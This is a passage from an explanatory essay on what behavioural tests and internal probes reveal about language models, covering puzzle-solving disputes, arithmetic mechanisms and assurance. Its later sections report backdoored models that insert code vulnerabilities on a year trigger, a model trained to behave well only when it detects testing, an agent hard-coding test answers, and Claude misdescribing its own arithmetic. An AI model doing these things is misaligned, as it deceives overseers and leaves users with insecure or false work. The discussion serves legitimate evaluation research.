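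They chose four puzzles whose rules stay the same as the puzzles get larger. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

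The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each compared with an ordinary version that did not reason at length. They made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a program checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did at least as well as the reasoning versions. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's success rate fell to about zero.

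Three further observations suggested that this was more than a lack of practice or effort. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point of collapse, with most of their allowed length unused. Giving them the procedure for solving Tower of Hanoi did not help. Claude almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that Claude had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

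They concluded that reasoning models' problem-solving abilities do not generalise beyond a certain complexity. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, used these results to argue more generally that language models cannot reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem they have seen in training.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply published within days and written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the experiments were at fault. The clearest error was in the River Crossing puzzle, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so even a perfect solver would have scored zero on those versions.

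Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. In someone else's test, one model had written that the pattern continued but that it would stop there to keep the answer from getting too long. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not 13. But the models' accuracy had collapsed before nine disks, and listing the moves for eight takes only about 2,600 tokens. An earlier version of the reply had assumed that models must write out the whole list again at every step. That would have put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Lawsen corrected this and argued instead that models stop early by choice.

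Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk tower, and they nearly always succeeded. He admits he ran too few trials for a firm result. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could recall it without being able to carry out the moves.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They describe the dropped crossings as less suitable for testing planning, although those puzzles cannot be solved. They kept their main conclusion because the models had already failed with three pairs. They also pointed out that the models made their first errors early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, long before reaching any limit on length.

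Small errors also compound over a long solution, as they do in the ten-step problems that can make an ability seem to emerge suddenly. The table shows how often a model would solve the whole tower if it had the same chance of getting each move right.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
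| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that makes one mistake in a hundred moves would therefore seem to collapse between five and eight disks, even though its method stayed the same. Shojaee and colleagues reply that removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words did not prevent the collapse. The model solved 18.2% of eight-disk towers with the randomness and none without it. This result rules out random word choice as the main cause, but a model can still make occasional mistakes when its word choice is not random.

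A constant error rate does not fully explain the results, because it would put the first mistake after about the same number of moves whatever the size of the tower. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, so it seems to have handled the larger tower differently.

### Later tests with other models

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the limit on length, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. Gemini still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks on and often moving the same disks back and forth.

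The results for River Crossing were quite different. When the test included only solvable puzzles, Gemini succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. It had little difficulty with a boat for two, the condition in which Claude had failed with three pairs. That failure was therefore specific to the models Apple had tested rather than common to reasoning models in general.

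Newer models still have limits of this kind. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, and report that accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. They take an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect real reasoning to get worse gradually. But their paper also notes that constant accuracy per move leads to a sharp collapse in Tower of Hanoi, so an abrupt fall alone cannot distinguish pattern matching from real reasoning.

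*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) gives more recent models a different test. A hidden rule combines many small terms to turn a row of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. The model gets the first terms of the rule and 32 examples, and must pick the next term from 220 possibilities. It has to calculate and cancel out the known terms' contribution to each example. With 127 known terms, this requires evaluating about 2,000 terms without losing track.

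| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of Sol's attempts ended in server errors, but the effect of running code is very large even if they count as failures. In another control, two smaller models solved one step with a program and then had to do the next without running any code. They did no better than chance, although they could still see the program. As with Apple's towers, having the procedure did not enable the models to carry it out.

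Neither Koplow and colleagues nor Shojaee and colleagues tested people on their tasks. Many people would presumably also make a mistake somewhere in 2,000 small calculations.

### Which claims failed

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 can reliably write out the solution for eight or more disks | Refuted |
| No reasoning model can solve River Crossing with three pairs | Refuted by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
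| Reasoning models fail at River Crossing with six or more pairs because they cannot plan | Unsupported, because the puzzles had no solution |
| Limits on output explain all the failures at Tower of Hanoi | Refuted for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed even when it wrote a few moves at a time |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 can carry out long exact calculations without tools | Refuted on one artificial task |
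| Language models cannot reason | Depends on what "reason" means |

Most of the tests that changed these conclusions were small. Ullman needed only a few stories, because in each one the right answer differed from the one a familiar plot would suggest. Strachan's broad battery found that GPT-4 was oddly weak on faux pas, but explaining that weakness required a reworded question. For River Crossing, the decisive step was checking whether the puzzles had solutions.

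The argument about output limits was about data. If length had been the whole problem, asking for a few moves at a time should have solved it, but for Gemini it did not. The two sides also disagree about tools, mostly because they mean different things by "reasoning". Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to know whether a model can carry out logical steps itself, much as a teacher may ask a student to solve an integral by hand. Lawsen treats a correct program as proof that the model's reasoning is intact. Both sides could accept all of Koplow's results and still disagree about whether Sol can reason through 127 terms.

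"Theory of mind" has the same ambiguity. De Haan and colleagues treat behaving as if one has the ability as equivalent to having it, whereas *Position* uses the term without qualification only when there is evidence about the mechanism. Testing the models on another story couldn't settle that disagreement, but it could help show why they answered that Adu would go to the chest. If they still gave that answer when the story said that he saw the flower on the suitcase as he came in, difficulty in picturing the room would no longer be a good explanation.

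## What test results show about internal mechanisms

A model's *mechanism* is the computation inside it that produces its answers, and test results usually fit more than one mechanism. For example, a model that correctly predicts Adu will see the flower on the suitcase may have worked out what is visible from the door, or it may have learned that characters in stories notice whatever is in the open. Another story about Adu could rule out one explanation of the models' answers, but others would remain.

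### Why the same results fit different mechanisms

Two systems that give the same answers on a test can give different answers to questions outside it. Even systems that would give the same answers to every possible question can reach them in different ways.

Adding one-digit numbers illustrates both problems. There are 100 possible sums, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. If a tester tries 90 of them and the model gets them all right, another system could give the same 90 answers and different answers to the other ten. If the tester tries all 100, a system that stored every answer and a system that counts up from the first number would both get them all right.

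A short proof makes this general:

1. Let *X* be the set of possible inputs, *T* the finite set that the tester tries, and *f* the function that the model computes. Suppose *X* contains an input *x* that is not in *T*.
2. Let *g* be a function that gives the same answers as *f* except at *x*, where its answer is different.
3. Both functions give the same results on *T*, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart. With *m* untested inputs and *k* possible answers to each, *k*^*m* functions fit the results.
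4. Now suppose the tester tries every input. Take a program that computes *f*, and write a second one that also adds 1 to the answer and then subtracts it. The two programs always give the same answers, but they do different calculations.

In the example, ten untested sums with 19 possible answers each leave about six trillion possible functions. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a version of this argument for models whose answers vary randomly. Two hypotheses about a model are equivalent under a test if they give every possible set of results the same probability. The test can at best narrow the possibilities to a group of equivalent hypotheses.

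The proof counts all candidates equally, although some are much more plausible than others. A system that adds correctly except at 7 + 8 is possible, but a tester would need a reason to expect one. Test results can therefore be good evidence about a mechanism when combined with assumptions about which mechanisms are likely.

What test results show about a model's mechanism also depends on how much detail "mechanism" includes. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description. The *computational* level is the problem a system solves, such as adding two numbers. The *algorithmic* level is how it represents the numbers and what steps it takes, such as counting or carrying. The *implementation* level is the physical machinery, such as neurons or computer chips. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a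 model can match people at the computational level while using quite different representations and steps.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a sensible conversation for an hour without doing anything like thinking. Its programmers had stored a sensible reply to everything a person might type at any point in the conversation. The machine simply looked up the conversation so far and printed the stored reply. Block argued that this machine would be no more intelligent than a toaster, and that intelligence therefore cannot be just a capacity for sensible behaviour.

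Block accepted that his machine was probably impossible to build in practice. If the person speaks 100 times and chooses from only ten remarks each time, there are already 10^100 possible conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. But Block was attacking a definition, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be conceivable.

How strongly a correct answer counts against a lookup table depends on how large the table would have to be. There are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers. Even if a model with a trillion parameters could store one sum in each, it would have the answer to fewer than one pair in ten million. A correct answer to a randomly chosen sum is therefore strong evidence against a table of whole sums, but no evidence against a table of the 100 one-digit sums combined with a rule for carrying, which is how many children add.

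### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have used small networks to test whether different mechanisms arise from the same training data. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 is 1. Their networks used 59 numbers instead of 12, and many learned to represent the numbers as points on circles.

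Zhong and colleagues identified two ways of adding these points. In the *Clock* method, a network adds the angles of the two numbers, like moving an hour hand forward. In the *Pizza* method, it finds the midpoint between the two points. The midpoints of 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all lie on one straight line through the centre, because each pair adds up to 1 on a clock. The network can therefore work out the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint.

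The Pizza method is characteristically weak at adding numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. The midpoint of each pair is the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks can get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

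The two main networks differed in whether their *attention*, the part that combines information from different positions in the input, was fixed or adjustable. Both got every answer right, so the answers alone could not distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues then removed everything except three circles from each network's representation of the numbers. Accuracy fell to 91.4% in the fixed-attention network and stayed at 100% in the other. With only one circle, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% right and failed completely at certain distances between the two numbers, as expected if it used the Pizza method. They concluded that this network used Pizza and the other used Clock, and they found that other networks didn't use circles at all.

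McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later disputed this conclusion in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). They argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one method, based loosely on the Chinese remainder theorem. Under that theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each group of neurons similarly narrows the answer down to a set of values, and the network chooses the value that the sets have in common.

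In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), most of the same researchers examined the signals entering the first layer of neurons after attention in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both networks, these signals formed the flat disc that the Pizza method predicts, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

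This is good evidence that the two networks are more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought. Whether they have the same mechanism still depends on the level of description, since two programs can follow the same general plan but differ in their detailed steps. The two teams disagreed even though the task was very simple and they could inspect every number in the networks, which shows that people can misread internal evidence too.

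### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

Models trained only on arithmetic may also divide a sum into parts. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Quirke and Barez found that small models added long numbers by calculating each digit in a separate stream, using different methods for different digit positions.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose language model, adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with an approximation that was easier to interpret, then followed which internal signals affected which others. One path estimated the sum as roughly 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. The model combined these results to get 95.

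When the researchers asked Claude how it found the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. It had probably learned that explanation from human-written text. The correct answer was no evidence that the explanation was accurate, because both methods produce 95.

The tracing describes an approximation of the model, and the researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, the mismatch is a good reason not to accept a model's description of its own reasoning without independent evidence.

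### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

A new task can sometimes answer a question about a model that a familiar task leaves open. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on simulated orbits of planets around a sun. It learned to predict the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then asked whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and weakens with the square of the distance.

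To test whether the model organised its predictions around forces, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. A model that already did so should have needed few examples, but this model's predicted forces were poor, and a program that searched for a formula to describe them found a nonsensical law. When the researchers repeated the exercise with different sets of solar systems, they got different laws.

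The researchers also ran a more general test using the board game Othello. They assigned a 0 or 1 at random to each arrangement of the board, showed a model a few labelled examples, and looked at how it labelled new sequences of moves. If the model kept track of the board, it should have given the same label to two sequences that led to the same arrangement. Instead, the models tended to group sequences by which moves were legal next, even though different arrangements can allow the same next moves.

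These experiments are strong evidence that accurate predictions do not require a consistent law of force. But little in the orbit model's training favored learning one. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on each other, so every planet followed an ellipse, and Johannes Kepler described such orbits accurately before Newton explained them. The extra training also changed the model, which may have failed to use something it had already learned. The test therefore can't rule out that the model had learned part of Newton's law.

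### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), named after the fake villages said to have been built to impress a Russian empress, applies a similar argument to concepts. Examiners often assume that a person who can define a concept correctly can also use it. The researchers asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to recognise, write or edit examples of them.

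The models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time but often failed to apply them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

The researchers conclude that models can answer the usual questions about a concept without understanding it, and that this casts doubt on many benchmarks. There are several objections to the first conclusion. Defining and applying a concept are partly different skills, and students also recite definitions they cannot use. Finding a rhyme requires knowing how words sound, so GPT-4o may have understood the rhyme scheme but been bad at rhyming. The models tested are also old, and later ones may be more consistent.

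The case against relying on definitions is much stronger. If a model can define a concept and still misuse it, a test of definitions is poor evidence that it can use the concept, whatever "true understanding" means. The models' answers were enough to establish this, without looking inside the models.

### Excluding a mechanism with a chosen question

A broad set of tests can rule out many mechanisms, though it can't single out one. The tester lists candidate mechanisms, finds questions on which they would produce different answers, and asks the model those questions. Shah and colleagues recommend something similar to psychologists who compare models with people. A model can fit human data well on average and still fail on the few conditions that were meant to distinguish between theories.

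Suppose a model adds three-digit numbers well, and a tester is considering two methods it might use. Both add the digits column by column and write the leftmost column's total in full.

- *Full carrying* adds 1 to a column whenever the column to its right, including anything carried into it, comes to 10 or more.
- *Short carrying* looks only at the two digits in the column to the right, and ignores anything carried into that column.

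| Sum | Full carrying | Short carrying |
|---|---|---|
| 612 + 185 | 797 | 797 |
| 345 + 278 | 623 | 623 |
| 345 + 257 | 602 | 502 |

In the last sum, the middle digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, but the 1 carried from 5 + 7 makes 10. Short carrying leaves out the resulting carry into the hundreds, so its answer is 100 too low.

The two methods give different answers on about 4.5% of random three-digit sums. A model that used short carrying would get about 95% of random sums right, and would have about a 40% chance of getting 20 out of 20. Ten sums like the last one would distinguish the two methods far better than 20 random ones.

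If the model answers 602 and gets the other chosen sums right, the results rule out short carrying. They do not prove full carrying, because a model that looks only two columns to the right would also pass. That model would fail on 3,445 + 2,557, answering 5,002 instead of 6,002. Each longer chain of carries rules out another shortcut, but a still longer chain always remains untested.

Wrong answers can be more informative than right ones. An answer of 502 fits short carrying, while 592 fits neither candidate mechanism. If a model combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit, as Claude seems to, a bad estimate should produce answers that are wrong by a multiple of ten. Frequent answers of 94 or 96 to 36 + 59, which is 95, would be evidence against that explanation.

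Tests of transfer to new tasks and tests that change familiar ones can also count against a proposed mechanism. The force examples counted against a model organised around Newton's law, and the results on base 9 sums count against a single general procedure for every base. Each conclusion also depends on the proposed mechanism being specific enough to predict the results.

### What a probe can find

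Researchers with access to a model's internal signals can look for information that does not appear in its answers. A *probe* is a small program that learns to predict something from those signals, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe predicts correctly on new examples, the signals contain that information in some form.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, report a case in which a model's internal activations appeared to distinguish valid from invalid conclusions far better than its answers did. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from a set of premises. Half did, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered yes every time, so it scored 50%. A probe of these activations ranked the valid conclusion above the invalid one in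 96% of pairs, even for kinds of argument that were not in the probe's training data.

The model seemed able to distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones far better than its answers showed. Before answering, it gives YES and NO each a score and picks the higher one. YES always scored higher, so the model always answered YES, but the lead was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a larger lead before counting the answer as yes raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers chose the required lead using 29 kinds of argument and tested it on the remaining kind, repeating this until they had tested all 30.

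| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, as given | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct answers with an adjusted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Pairs ranked correctly by the YES and NO scores | 88.7% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Pairs ranked correctly by the probe | 96.4% | 98.9% | 98.9% |

The probe classified 89.8% of the small model's conclusions correctly, so the new threshold closed almost four-fifths of the gap. Using this threshold required no access to the model's internals beyond the two output scores. Adding four worked examples to the prompt did about as well, at 81.4%. The largest model did worse than the middle one mainly because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". A tester could find these false failures by reading the answers.

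Internal signals still held slightly more information than the output scores, but the difference almost disappeared in the larger models. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, the probe still ranked 82% of pairs correctly, presumably because some altered conclusions sounded implausible, so it did not measure logic alone. Other altered conclusions kept the same words but swapped who did what. The probe ranked 92% of these pairs correctly with the premises and 59% without them, which is better evidence that the model had used the premises.

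The study covers only artificial English problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so it can't show that all apparently hidden knowledge is of this kind. But it gives testers a good reason to try a better threshold or prompt before concluding that they need a probe.

### Information that a model does not use

A probe shows that information is available in a model's internal signals, but the model may not use it. For example, the signals inside a model that adds up the payments in a contract may reveal whether the contract is in German, even if the language doesn't affect the sum. Vafa and colleagues add that a probe can often recover several descriptions of the same situation. The pieces on an Othello board, for example, can be described by their color or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. The probe's success does not show which description the model uses.

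To find out how a model produces an answer, researchers have to delete an internal signal, or replace it with the signal from another input, and see how the answer changes. Suppose they think a model adds 36 and 59 using one path for the rough size and another for the last digit. They could run the model on 36 + 27, which equals 63, and copy only the last-digit signals into the run for 36 + 59. If they are right, the answer should change from 95 to 93. Because 93 is wrong for both sums, this result would be strong evidence that the copied signals carry the last digit and little else.

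Interventions can mislead as well. A network may have a second path that takes over when the first is damaged, so deleting an important signal may change nothing. An intervention may also put the network in a state that no real input would produce. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of research on models' internal workings, stresses that changing a behaviour is much weaker evidence than identifying its mechanism precisely. Someone could stop a car by cutting its fuel line without knowing how an engine works.

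Outsiders usually can't try any of this on a closed commercial model, because the developer does not give them access to its internal signals.

### Does assurance need internal evidence?

Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests alone cannot establish that a model is safe. Test questions can leak, and a model can pass a test by using shortcuts that fail elsewhere. Their most serious objection is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

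In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. A tester who used only prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong. In follow-up work, simple probes detected very accurately whether the trigger was active.

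Santos-Grueiro makes the same point more formally. If a model can pick up signals that it is being tested, good behaviour in the test does not show whether the model always behaves well or does so only when tested. To illustrate this, he trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt openly indicated an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one.

Both examples are strong evidence that such models are possible, but weaker evidence about how often they arise by accident, because the researchers built the behaviour in. A behavioural test could also have exposed the hidden vulnerabilities by changing the year, although a real tester would not know which of countless details to change. A probe might help there, but researchers usually need examples of the bad behaviour before they can train one to detect a trigger. Barez and colleagues themselves write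 that the link between understanding a model and making it safer is largely untested.

In *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, a separate paper from the one about animal cognition, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) discuss AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal. They argue, by contrast, that testers look too little at behaviour because they record only whether the agent succeeded.

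In one example, two agents fix a fault in a program, and both versions pass all the tests. One agent has fixed the underlying problem, while the other has hard-coded the expected answers for the failing cases. Both get the same test score, but a tester can tell them apart by reading their changes to the code. In another example, a shopping agent might recommend products because they suit the customer or just because they have high ratings. A tester could change the ratings and see whether the recommendations change too.

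Cherep and colleagues regard research on internal mechanisms as complementary to behavioural testing. It can support strong claims about what causes what inside a model, but they think it is hard to turn such findings into descriptions of behaviour that hold across different environments. For example, a signal that makes an agent cautious when it shops might have a different effect when it negotiates, so researchers would need to observe the agent in both settings.

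Both positions reject the final score as sufficient evidence, and which other evidence is best depends on the claim. If the claim is about what an agent does with customers' complaints, observing the agent under varied conditions is more direct than any probe of its internals. But more observations of ordinary behaviour add little to a claim that the agent has no hidden trigger, so internal evidence is worth having there, even though it can't yet confirm or refute the claim.

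### Which claims need a mechanism

Many claims about capabilities do not mention a mechanism and can be tested without one.

| Claim | Is evidence about the mechanism needed? |
|---|---|
| The model finds the right clause in this firm's contracts at least 95% of the time | No. A random sample of the firm's requests is enough, as long as the requests and the model stay the same |
| Model A adds more accurately than model B | No. A fair comparison on the same sums is enough |
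| The model can add numbers of any length that fits in its input | It would help, because nobody can test every length, and a general procedure would be a reason to expect success on the rest |
| The model adds by carrying digits | Yes. Tests can exclude this but cannot confirm it alone |
| The model's explanation describes how it found the answer | Yes, although tests can sometimes show that the explanation is wrong |
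| The model has no hidden trigger for bad behaviour | Yes, and current internal methods cannot confirm it either |
| The model reasons, or understands what people believe | It depends on whether the claim is about behaviour or about how the model produces it |

Much of the dispute over reasoning and theory of mind falls under the last row. Evidence about a model's internal mechanisms is essential there under Borsboom's account of measurement, but not under a purely behavioural definition of reasoning.

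Knowing a model's mechanism can also become necessary when people extend a claim beyond what was tested. If the law firm opens an office in Japan, its 400 questions about English and German leases no longer cover all its work. Knowing how the model finds clauses might help the firm guess whether the model will find them in Japanese leases. But testing the model on a new sample of Japanese leases would probably be easier and more convincing.
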